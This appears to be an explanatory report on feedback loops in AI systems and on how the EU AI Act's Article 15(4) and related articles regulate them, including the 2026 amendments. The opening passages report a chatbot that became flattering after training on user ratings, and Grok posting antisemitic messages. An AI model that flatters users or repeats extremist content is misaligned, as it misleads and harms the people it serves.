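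The episode is evidence of one pass through the loop, from users' ratings to a changed model. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures, so how much the thumbs signal contributed is unknown. A second pass, in which OpenAI trained on users' ratings of the flattering model, might have amplified the effect, especially if flattery had changed what those users considered a good answer.

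### Published outputs that a search tool finds

A chatbot that can search the web may find pages about its own past behaviour. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed outdated code in an update for making Grok susceptible to users' existing posts, including extremist ones.

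The name then became a meme and caused a second problem. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in a software developer's blog post (Willison, 2025), Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found the meme. An earlier output had spread through other people's posts and become the basis for a new answer.

xAI responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives with each conversation. The new text told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. Another new line told it not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of "past Grok", Musk or xAI. These instructions cover questions about Grok and its opinions. On other subjects, a page that repeats what the model once wrote may look like any other source.

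Druck and Smith (2026) simulated that more general loop in *RAG Collapse*. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that a search tool supplies. The researchers used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and 1,019 questions, such as who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are. In each round, a model with fixed weights answered the question ten times from a set of web pages, then turned one or more of its answers into articles that replaced some of the pages or joined them.

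In 79.6% of the 1,528 runs, the answers collapsed, meaning that all ten named the same people, products or places, or that the answers the researchers compared were all paraphrases of each other. The answers did not collapse when Druck and Smith added no articles by the model. For questions like the one about Twitch, replacing a single page with such an article raised the share of collapsed answers from 3% to 23%. In the most realistic design, the new articles competed with the original pages in a search, and about three-quarters of the runs with GPT-5.2 Chat still collapsed. The models cited their own articles more often than expected from the number of those articles, even after the researchers controlled for quality.

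Repeated runs of the Twitch question ended with different streamers, much as chance determined which district got all the patrols in FRA's simulations. But these runs added no new human writing and rested on the assumption that people publish the model's answers without changing their substance. New human writing or substantial editing could slow the loop. Druck and Smith work at Graphite, which advises companies on how to appear in search results and AI answers.

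The risk on the real web depends partly on how many of the pages that AI search tools cite are machine-written. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of several tools, give much lower figures for ChatGPT than Druck and Smith do:

| Study | Detection software | Share of ChatGPT's cited sources classed as AI-written |
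|---|---|---|
| Graphite, data from June 2025 | Surfer | 18% (articles only) |
| Druck and Smith, data from January 2026 | GPTZero | 38.9% |
| Druck and Smith, data from June 2026 | GPTZero | 42.7% |
| *Synthetic Sources?*, published in May 2026 | Pangram | 7.3% |

The studies used different software and questions, and Druck and Smith also counted pages that the software classed as mixed. Only Druck and Smith's two figures are directly comparable with each other, and they rose by about 4 percentage points in five months. The audit also found large differences between tools, with 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot and 9.4% for Perplexity. None of these figures measures how often a model cites pages it wrote itself, which is what the simulations assume.

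Search engines can strengthen the loop by ranking machine-written pages above others. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 queries and added 20 AI-written pages per query, designed to rank well. The AI pages made up 67% of the collection but about 80% of the top ten results, so the odds that a top result was AI-written were about twice the odds for the collection as a whole. In the urn model of policing, an advantage of only 1.1 was enough for a runaway loop. However, Yu and colleagues generated all the AI pages from the original ones, so their experiment measured only the ranking step of the loop.

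The accuracy of the final answers stayed between about 68% and 71%, partly because the AI pages were more often correct than the originals. A company that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed that most of its evidence now came from AI pages. When Yu and colleagues instead added deliberately misleading pages, a ranking system based on a language model kept nearly all of them out of the top ten. With BM25, a standard formula that ranks pages by keywords, misleading pages made up 19% of the top ten.

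Search models can learn to prefer machine-written text during training. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested models that represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, using human passages and AI versions with the same meaning. Before the models were trained on examples of relevant results, their preferences were mixed. One model, Contriever, favoured human text on both test collections before this training, but favoured AI text on both after training on MS MARCO, a widely used set of search queries and answers. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests that this happens because such training data can make superficial features of a text a useful clue to relevance, and AI text has more of those features.

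Commercial search engines may behave differently from these models. Graphite found that AI wrote 14% of the articles in Google's results in June 2025 but only 7% of those in first place. This lower ranking could weaken a loop through Google, although the comparison can't show whether Google ranked the articles lower because AI wrote them or because they came from less established websites.

### Context, memory and an agent's own work

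Every conversation with a chatbot contains a loop through direct reuse, which can close within seconds. To produce the next reply, the program gives the model the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies. If an early reply contains a mistake, later replies may build on it as if it were true.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a feedback loop called self-conditioning, in which past errors in a model's context make further errors more likely. The researchers searched records of failed agent tasks for cases where the agent kept repeating or building on its own mistakes. They found such cases in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistance, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. These are rough estimates, because whether a step was a mistake is often a matter of judgement.

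Telling an agent that it is repeating itself may not help. *DeLoop* (2026) describes a test in which a program refused any action that the agent had already taken and returned the earlier result instead. The small language model Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeated action in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the program. Further training reduced the share to 13.6% by using cases in which the agent had eventually found a better action by itself, and teaching the model to prefer that action. This remedy changes the model's weights, although the loop does not change them. Deleting the history is a poor alternative, because agents also need it. *DeLoop* cites research in which removing an agent's plans from its context sharply reduced performance.

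An agent's mistakes can also persist outside the conversation. If an agent wrongly changes a software setting, later tests of that software will produce misleading results, even if someone clears the agent's history. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves the context and the working environment together at regular points. The agent can return both to an earlier state and try again with information from the failed attempt. This raised success rates across several models and tasks, but it works only in an environment that the developer controls and cannot undo actions such as sending an email.

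Stored memory extends the loop from one task to the next. Many agents store records of past tasks and general rules derived from those records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a wrong rule can return after it is deleted, which they call error reproduction. The agent follows the rule in a new task and stores a record of the resulting actions. After the rule is deleted, the agent derives it again from that record.

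They compared several kinds of memory over ten rounds of updates, using three language models and three sets of tasks. Their method, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records but writes new guidance for each task and discards that guidance afterward. The table gives the average success rate over all nine combinations of model and task set, along with two results on ScienceWorld, a set of simple science tasks.

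| What the agent keeps between tasks | Average of nine combinations | ScienceWorld, Llama-4-Scout | ScienceWorld, Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | 9.4% | 44.2% |
| Records | 53.5% | 20.0% | 51.7% |
| Rules | 49.0% | 18.9% | 46.7% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% | 7.2% | 56.3% |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% | 30.6% | 54.1% |

Memory usually helped, but adding permanent rules to the records lowered the average by about 4 points. With Llama-4-Scout, an agent that kept both records and rules did worse on ScienceWorld than one with no memory, but with Gemma-4-31B the same combination did best. Perhaps Gemma wrote better rules or was better at ignoring bad ones.

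The success rates do not show how much of the damage came from error reproduction, because a bad rule also does harm each time the agent rereads it. Wang and colleagues found that new rules tended to have faults similar to those of earlier ones, but this is a correlation, and an agent might repeat a mistake without being influenced by its memory. Their method also chooses between several ways of using the records, which may account for part of its advantage. The method does not remove the loop entirely, because the records still contain actions that the agent took under bad guidance.

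## What the EU AI Act requires and how its wording changed

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its main rule on feedback loops is one sentence in Article 15(4), which applies to high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. The final text requires the provider (the body that develops a system and places it on the market) to design such a system to eliminate the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or to reduce it "as far as possible". The provider must also address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

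The sentence does not require anyone to test for a loop. A provider's duty to look for one comes from other articles, on risk management, data and monitoring.

### When the duty applies

The duty applies only to high-risk systems. This category covers certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives university admissions and credit scoring as examples. Annex III also lists recruitment, so a résumé-screening tool counts. A film recommender or a general chatbot usually doesn't, even if its feedback loop is strong.

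For the rule to apply, the system must also continue to learn after release. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describes such systems as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions. Nolte and colleagues take the rule to concern online learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters as new data arrive. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that engineers retrain by hand once a year, although the same loop can form more slowly. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers of fixed models can't ignore loops either. Article 15(1) requires a system's accuracy to stay consistent throughout its lifecycle, and a loop can reduce it.

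Another condition is that the outputs are "possibly biased". The Act does not define bias. Statisticians use the word for any systematic error, while Article 10 covers biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The word "possibly" means that a provider can't wait until someone has proved a bias.

Those outputs must then influence "input for future operations". The Act defines input data as the data from which a system produces an output, and defines training data separately. Nolte and colleagues read "input" more broadly, describing the problem as bias in newly collected training data. A literal reading would exclude the interview results from which a hiring tool learns, leaving a rule about learning systems with little to apply to.

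If a system meets all these conditions, its provider has to reduce the risk of a loop "as far as possible" and mitigate any loop that forms anyway. The provider of a résumé tool might reduce the risk by having the tool recommend some applicants at random, and then give more weight to records of the kinds of applicant it rarely selects. Other articles limit this duty. Article 8 lets the provider take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, and Article 9 allows some risk to remain, so a bank would not have to lend to everyone to complete its records.

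### From "used as an input" to "influencing input"

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 used a narrower phrase, requiring mitigation of biased outputs "due to outputs used as an input for future operations". On its face, this describes direct reuse, in which a system's output itself becomes input data.

The wording changed while France held the rotating presidency of the Council, which represents the member states' governments. On 13 January 2022, France circulated a redraft of Articles 8 to 15. The redraft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), replaced "used as" with "influencing". According to the accompanying note, the change clarifies that providers should take measures to prevent biased output due to "'feedback loops' and their indirect effects".

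That explanation is the best evidence of what the drafters intended, but it is ambiguous. "Their indirect effects" could refer to outputs that reach later inputs indirectly, for example through people's decisions, or to harm that a loop causes further on. The change of verb fits the first meaning better, because covering later harm would not require replacing "used as". The Presidency also presented the change as a clarification, which suggests that it did not think it was creating a new duty. The word "indirect" appears only in the note, not in the article.

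| Text | How outputs reach the input | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | "used as an input" | Mitigate |
| Council Presidency draft, January 2022 | "influencing an input" | Mitigate |
| Council position, December 2022 | "influencing input" | Eliminate or reduce the risk, and mitigate |
| Parliament's amendments, June 2023 | "influencing input" | Mitigate, and also deal with malicious manipulation of inputs |
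| Final Act, 2024 | "influencing input" | Eliminate or reduce the risk, and mitigate |

The Council of the EU adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, as its *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) announced. This version added the task of eliminating or reducing the risk. The sentence began with the new task and then ran on into "are duly addressed with appropriate mitigation measures", leaving "are" without a subject. The drafters had evidently joined two versions without deleting the leftover words. The final Act corrected the grammar and kept both tasks.

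By then the words "due to outputs" had also gone, which reversed the order of cause and effect. In the Commission's version, reusing outputs makes later outputs biased, whereas in the later versions, outputs that may already be biased affect later inputs. A loop that starts from unbiased outputs, as in some of the policing simulations, fits the older order more easily. The newer wording can cover it only through the word "possibly".

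The European Parliament (2023) adopted its own amendments on 14 June 2023. Amendment 327 used the Council's phrase, "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and added that providers must deal with malicious manipulation of the inputs a system learns from during operation. The corresponding sentence in the final Act omits this addition, although Article 15(5) deals separately with attempts to manipulate training data.

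Both institutions had settled on "influencing" before they negotiated the final text, so the word was not a last-minute compromise. Neither defined it. Parliament came closest in another amendment, to a recital on the definition of an AI system. The amendment described a system that takes inputs from its environment and influences that environment through its output, "even by merely introducing new information to it". This comes close to describing indirect influence. The final recitals leave this passage out, but the Act still defines AI systems by outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments".

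Parliament also added feedback loops to the rules on data. The Commission's version of Article 10(2)(f) required only an "examination in view of possible biases". Amendment 285 specified which biases mattered and added "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Those words are now in the Act, and they do not refer to systems that continue to learn.

### The articles that require providers to look

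In December 2022, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights used its policing simulations to argue for a more explicit duty to assess algorithms used in decisions about people, both before deployment and regularly afterwards. It recommended that the law make these assessments mandatory for providers and users of high-risk systems, as part of risk management. The final Act includes much of this, but spreads it over several articles and requires more of providers than of users.

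Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the life of a high-risk AI system. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and test the system before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance. After release, it must take monitoring results into account. Researchers have described the hiring loop often enough that the provider of a résumé tool would have difficulty arguing that the loop was unforeseeable.

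The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. This limit appeared in the same French draft of January 2022. It matters for feedback loops because their strength often depends on how the customer uses the system. An employer that interviews only the ten highest-scoring applicants creates a stronger selection effect than one that also interviews some lower-scoring applicants. The provider can't make that choice for the employer, but it can explain the consequences in the instructions.

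Under Article 10(2)(f), the provider must examine its training, validation and testing data for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs. Article 10(2)(g) requires measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases it finds. The provider of a résumé tool would have to ask how the people in its records got interviews, because checking only whether each recorded result was correct would miss the feedback loop.

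After a system's release, Article 72 requires the provider to actively collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to check that it still meets the requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must include interactions with other AI systems. In a hospital, that could mean checking whether a kidney-injury model has changed the outcomes from which a mortality model learns. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data of law-enforcement users, so a company that sells crime forecasts might be unable to obtain the patrol records it would need to find a feedback loop.

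Deployers, the Act's term for bodies that use a system professionally, have lighter duties. Under Article 26 they must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor its operation. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it.

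Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Many feedback loops take longer than that to appear. A borrower may default years after a lender's model approved the loan, and by then the lender may have deleted the log that connects the score with the outcome. A provider that expects a slow loop can ask deployers to keep logs for longer, if data protection law allows it.

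Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must update the assessment when it is out of date, but the Act sets no timetable. A private employer that uses a tool to screen résumés usually has no such duty. This is the largest gap between the Act and the rights agency's proposal, because the employer may be the only party that can see whom the tool has excluded.

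### Updates planned in advance

A system that keeps learning soon differs from the version that was checked before release. This check, called the conformity assessment, establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries it out itself.

The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A system that continues to learn might need a new assessment after every update, but Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.

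How well the exception works for feedback loops depends on how the provider describes the planned changes. Suppose a résumé tool recommends 10% of a group's applicants when the provider assesses it, and each monthly update lowers that share by half a percentage point. If the plan allows any update that changes the share by less than one point, every update complies, and after a year the share is 4%. If the plan instead requires the share to stay within two points of the assessed version, the fifth update violates it. A provider that recorded only "monthly retraining" could claim that it had planned every result. That argument would be weak because the exception requires the provider to determine changes in performance as well as in the system. However, the Act does not specify how precise the plan must be.

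A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk tool becomes the provider of the modified system and takes over the provider's duties. An employer could do this by retraining the tool on its own records in a way that the original plan did not cover. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, the original provider will have to give such a customer the technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This will give an employer that inherits a feedback loop some means of finding out about it. The original provider is exempt from this obligation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, but the exemption doesn't cover tools that were high-risk from the start.

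### The 2026 amendments

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the wording of Article 15(4) but postponed its application. The duties for high-risk systems had been due to start in August 2026, according to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre. The regulation cites delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations.

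| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15(4) applies to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15(4) applies to high-risk products under Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

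Systems already on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could put a self-updating résumé tool into service in November 2027 and argue that later learning, which follows the original design, does not trigger the duty. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems for public authorities but has no end date for private companies, so some of the longest-running feedback loops may stay outside Article 15(4).

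The regulation also changed which products Article 15 covers. Machinery moved to a part of Annex I where the article does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. For other products, including medical devices, the Commission can limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where sector-specific law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Whether a hospital's mortality model must comply with the feedback-loop sentence itself may therefore depend on a decision the Commission has yet to make.

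Article 4a is the amendment that deals most directly with feedback loops. Companies often can't tell whether a system is becoming biased against an ethnic group or people with a disability unless they know who belongs to those groups, but EU data protection law restricts the use of that information. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed the information to detect and correct bias. Article 4a takes over that exception and extends it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. The extension mentions biases that arise "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

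The regulation cites risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences as an example of systems that can restrict people's rights without being classed as high-risk. It also states that deployers' actions can cause bias. Both points apply to feedback loops, since a deployer's decisions often determine which outcomes are recorded.

The permission has strict conditions. The check must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for it. The organisation must restrict access and reuse, protect the data and record why it needed them. Two further conditions make loops difficult to study:

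- Nobody else may receive or access the data. In a hiring loop, the employer knows who got an interview and the provider knows how the model changed, but neither can send sensitive data to the other under this exception.
- The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A loop can recreate a bias after someone has corrected it, and the organisation would then have to collect the data again in order to notice.

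The extended permission is also optional. Its last sentence states that it "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction". An employer may use it to look for a loop in its résumé tool, but can't break Article 4a by failing to look. Article 10, however, will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data anyway.

### Vague terms and unfinished standards

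The Act gives no measure for how large a feedback loop's effect may be. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls the robustness provisions, including the one on feedback loops, vague because they set general objectives without parameters, metrics or thresholds. Robustness means that a system keeps performing well despite errors and changing conditions. The vagueness matters more because most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems and can choose a test that those systems will pass.

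Nolte and colleagues find similar problems elsewhere in Article 15. For example, performance must be "consistent", but the Act does not explain how to measure consistency. They suggest that low variance over time in a measure such as accuracy could count as consistent performance. That would be a poor test for feedback loops on its own, because performance can also be steady when a loop has settled in a bad state, as in the earlier price forecast example.

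The EU usually keeps the law general and puts technical detail into harmonised standards. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has asked for standards, among them risk management, accuracy, robustness, and quality management with monitoring after release.

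Only the quality management standard, EN 18286, has got that far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard to support the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its reference. The standard helps providers organise their procedures, including those for monitoring, but doesn't set a limit on feedback loops.

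The standard most relevant to Article 15(4) is prEN 18229-2, which covers accuracy and robustness. The draft's comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry, *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (ISS, 2025). The draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. The Commission had originally wanted the standards by 30 April 2025.

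The Commission's guidelines are also incomplete. *EU AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Arthur Cox, reported in June 2026 that the Commission had released draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, but the Act sets no deadline for them. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, is due three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. The original Act had set a deadline of February 2026 for a binding template.

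A standard could settle whether periodic retraining counts as continued learning for the purpose of the tests, how many updates a provider should simulate, and which groups and outcomes it should compare. It could also require providers to compare updated versions with the one originally assessed, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed.

A useful standard would have to limit the accumulated effect as well as the loop gain, because errors can build up over many updates even in a stable loop. The standard could not settle the legal meaning of "influencing", because only the EU's courts can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

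One general standard is unlikely to fit both hospitals and employers. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared terms and principles, separate standards for particular fields, and a public collection of tests that providers can add to. This would suit feedback loops, since a hospital can't withhold treatment at random as easily as a website can shuffle its recommendations. But their account of robustness, which compares a system's performance on normal and disturbed inputs, would need adapting. In a feedback loop, the system itself causes the disturbance, so a provider can't prepare one set of disturbed inputs and use it for every version of the model.

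## Which loops a duty catches: reused outputs and influential outputs

During drafting, the AI Act's wording changed from outputs "used as an input" to outputs "influencing input". The change matters only if some feedback loops fit one phrase and not the other. Turning each phrase into a yes-or-no test can show whether any do.

### The two tests

Let *Y* be all the outputs a system produces over some period, such as a month of credit scores. Let *D* be the data the same system later receives as input or learns from.

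A system meets the reuse test if items from *Y* appear in *D*. Their format may have changed, as when a machine translation is posted on a web page, but the output itself must be in *D*. An auditor can apply this test by comparing the items in *Y* with those in *D*.

A system meets the influence test if changing its outputs would change the distribution of the later data. In symbols, there must be two sets of outputs, *y* and *y′*, that the system could have produced and for which

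P(*D* | do(*Y* = *y*)) ≠ P(*D* | do(*Y* = *y′*)).

P(*D* | …) is the probability distribution of the later data *D* under the condition after the bar. The expression do(*Y* = *y*), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the outputs *Y* to *y* and leaves everything before them unchanged.

The "do" is necessary because outputs can be correlated with later data without affecting them. Suppose it rains on 80% of the days when a model forecasts rain and on 10% of the others. Swapping the forecasts would not have changed which days were wet, so the model fails the influence test even though its forecasts are correlated with its later data.

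The test applies to all the outputs of a period together because a single output may have no effect. Telling one driver about a traffic jam doesn't change the traffic, but if a navigation company tells 10,000 drivers, many of them take another road.

Any system that meets the reuse test also meets the influence test, because changing a stored output changes the data that contain it. The change in wording from reuse to influence can therefore bring more loops under the duty but can't exclude any that it already covered.

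| System | What enters the later data | Reuse test | Influence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on its own labels | The labels | Yes | Yes |
| Patrol allocation | Crimes that officers find or residents report | No | Yes |
| Lending | Repayments and defaults of accepted borrowers | No | Yes |
| Hospital warning | What happened to patients after staff responded | No | Yes |
| Recommender | Clicks and viewing times | Only if the log also contains the recommendations | Yes |
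| Chatbot tuned on ratings | Ratings, usually with the replies that users rated | Usually | Yes |
| Fixed model that retrieves web pages | Pages that copy or discuss earlier answers | Only if a page copies an answer | Yes |

Patrol allocation shows the difference between reused and influential outputs most clearly. When an officer follows a forecast and finds a burglary, the police database records the offence, place and time, but not the forecast. An auditor who compared a year of forecasts with a year of crime records would find no forecasts among the records, so the system fails the reuse test.

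The system meets the influence test because changing the forecast changes the distribution of new crime records. In the urn model, an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. Without residents' reports, a forecast that sends the officer to A gives a 10% chance of a new record from A and no chance of one from B, while a forecast that sends the officer to B gives an 11% chance of one from B and no chance of one from A. Residents' reports would add records from both districts under either forecast, but the distributions would still differ.

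The result of the reuse test can depend on which records an organisation keeps. One platform may log only clicks, while another also logs which items it showed and in what position. The same loop runs on both, but only the second platform's log contains outputs. A platform also needs the position data to correct for position bias. A duty limited to reuse would therefore apply to the platform that can correct its loop, while the other could avoid the duty by storing less.

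The reuse test correctly covers the chatbot, but for the wrong reason. It applies because training usually needs the reply as well as the rating. But the chatbot becomes more flattering because users approve of flattery, and checking the stored replies for factual errors would not reveal that. The test is harder to apply to web pages. A page that quotes an answer reuses it, and a news report about the answer only reflects its influence, but many pages paraphrase. A reuse test would need a rule for how much of the output a page must retain to count as reuse.

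Legal commentary supports the wider reading of the final Act. Nolte and colleagues name distribution shift and selection bias as the most common problems with feedback loops, and neither requires a stored output. They also cite recital 67, under which a loop occurs when a system's output influences its input in future operations.

### Systems that continue to learn

The wider verb makes no difference to systems that do not "continue to learn" after release. It is unclear whether that phrase includes a model that its provider retrains every month or year before sending customers the new version.

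Recital 12 supports one argument against including a model that changes only when an engineer replaces it. The recital describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that allows a system to change while in use, and such a model does not obviously have that capacity. The Act also has separate rules for modifications, which could cover each new version.

The argument for including it is that the article doesn't specify who starts the learning or how often it happens. FRA counts batch models, which learn from accumulated data in rounds, among those that continue to learn after deployment. If a scheduled program and an engineer retrain the same model on the same data, they produce the same result and the same feedback loop, so it would be odd if the duty depended on which of them did the retraining.

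Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a retailer whose personnel department periodically retrains a screening tool on the latest twelve months of applications. The tool's performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this is routine maintenance or a substantial modification that requires a new assessment, and asks for guidance on how to distinguish the two. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, in a series that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft.

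The phrase "continue to learn" also appears in Article 43(4), which exempts planned changes from a new assessment. A provider that relies on this exemption for its monthly retraining can hardly argue that the same system does not continue to learn under Article 15(4). It could instead try to rely on the general definition of a substantial modification, which also excludes changes planned in the original assessment.

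Planned retraining on data from the system's own use is better read as continued learning. Rebuilding a model on data that the system could not have affected creates no feedback loop to regulate. A provider that reads the term more narrowly, to exclude planned retraining, must still examine its training data for bias under Article 10, which applies whether or not the system keeps learning.

Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act's requirements for high-risk uses apply to whole systems, of which the model is one component. A recruitment agent that writes rules about past candidates into its memory and then follows them has therefore arguably learned, even if its weights never change. This argument is much weaker for a model that only searches the web, because other people change the pages.

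### Harms other than bias

Article 15(4) concerns "possibly biased outputs", so its scope also depends on what counts as bias. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) quotes the Commission's impact assessment, which defines bias as systematic and repeatable errors that create unfair outcomes, such as favouring one group of users over another.

That definition leaves out some harmful errors. For example, retraining a hospital model can greatly increase its false alarms. A statistician would call this bias, because the model consistently overestimates risk. But if the extra alarms affected both sexes and all ethnic groups equally, a provider could argue that nobody had been treated unfairly.

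Self-fulfilling predictions are a larger gap because they may contain no error. The retrained model in the radiotherapy example is accurate because the hospital withholds treatment that would have saved some patients. Unless those patients belong disproportionately to a protected group, the output would not clearly count as biased under either the statistical definition or the Commission's.

Article 9's duty to manage foreseeable risks to health and safety fills part of this gap, but only for high-risk systems. It does not apply to a video platform that learns to keep people awake or a chatbot whose answers become more and more alike.

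### Place-based policing is probably not high-risk

Predictive policing is the standard example of a feedback loop, but software that forecasts where crime will happen is probably not high-risk under the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list of uses in Annex III as exhaustive. Five of those uses concern law enforcement:

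- assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- polygraphs and similar tools
- evaluating the reliability of evidence
- assessing whether particular people will offend or reoffend
- profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes

A program that ranks places from records of past incidents fits none of these. The original proposal had the same gap. FRA noted in 2022 that the proposal's feedback-loop rule applied to high-risk predictive policing but not to place-based systems. At the time, the Dutch police were using one such system, CAS, nationwide. It divides areas into squares of 125 by 125 metres and sorts them by their risk of crime.

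Some place-based programs might still qualify as high-risk. If the addresses of known offenders raised an area's score, the program might be profiling people. Annex III also includes systems that dispatch emergency services or decide which emergencies come first, so a program that planned patrols could be high-risk if it also ranked emergency calls. The guidelines are a draft, and a court could read Annex III differently.

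The Act also prohibits predicting, based solely on profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. Its rules on prohibited practices have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. This ban, too, covers predictions about people, not places. FRA used place-based policing to argue for mandatory assessments of feedback loops, but the law that followed does not require such an assessment for that use.

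The high-risk list covers only some of the other cases, and the distinctions can be unexpected. A model that scores a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but the European Commission excludes one that uses balance sheets to assess only companies. Annex III lists targeted job advertising under recruitment, so a system that does this is high-risk, while a film recommender is not. A hospital warning system is high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess.

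A provider can't avoid the classification just by having a person review each output. It can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people. A tool that scores applicants would therefore keep the classification even if recruiters made every final decision.

All seven systems in the table meet the influence test, but only lending to individuals and hospital warnings are normally high-risk.

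### Loops between different providers' systems

Schnurr describes a hospital that buys four AI systems from four vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that score when it suggests doses of anaesthetic, and system C uses it to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. System D uses C's estimates to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

The provider of A then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update follows a plan declared in advance, so A probably needs no new assessment. But the scores B and C now receive mean something different from the ones their providers tested. Even though C itself hasn't changed, it may start to miss patients whose condition is getting worse.

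This chain becomes a feedback loop if A's provider later retrains on the same hospital's records, because by then B, C and D have affected who survived surgery and who had complications. Each provider may know its own system well and still not know how the loop works.

Article 15(4) does not specify that the influenced input must belong to the same system. Read literally, "input for future operations" could include the input to C. But the words "feedback loops" follow in brackets, and a loop has to return to its starting point. A provider would also struggle to control what other companies' systems do with its scores.

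The European Commission proposes to treat linked systems as one for classification when their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. This would stop a provider from splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. The rule fits a linked pathway like the hospital's better than it fits separate models that affect each other only through the patients, like the kidney-injury and mortality models. The draft rule would determine whether the combination is high-risk, but not who must look for the loop.

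Deman finds a regulatory gap for bias that emerges from the interaction of several AI systems and can't be explained by examining any one of them alone. Two other articles narrow this gap. Article 72 requires providers to monitor interactions with other AI systems where relevant, and Article 25(4) requires written agreements with component suppliers. But neither article requires two vendors with no contract between them to share the records that would reveal a loop. The hospital may be the only party that can see all four systems.

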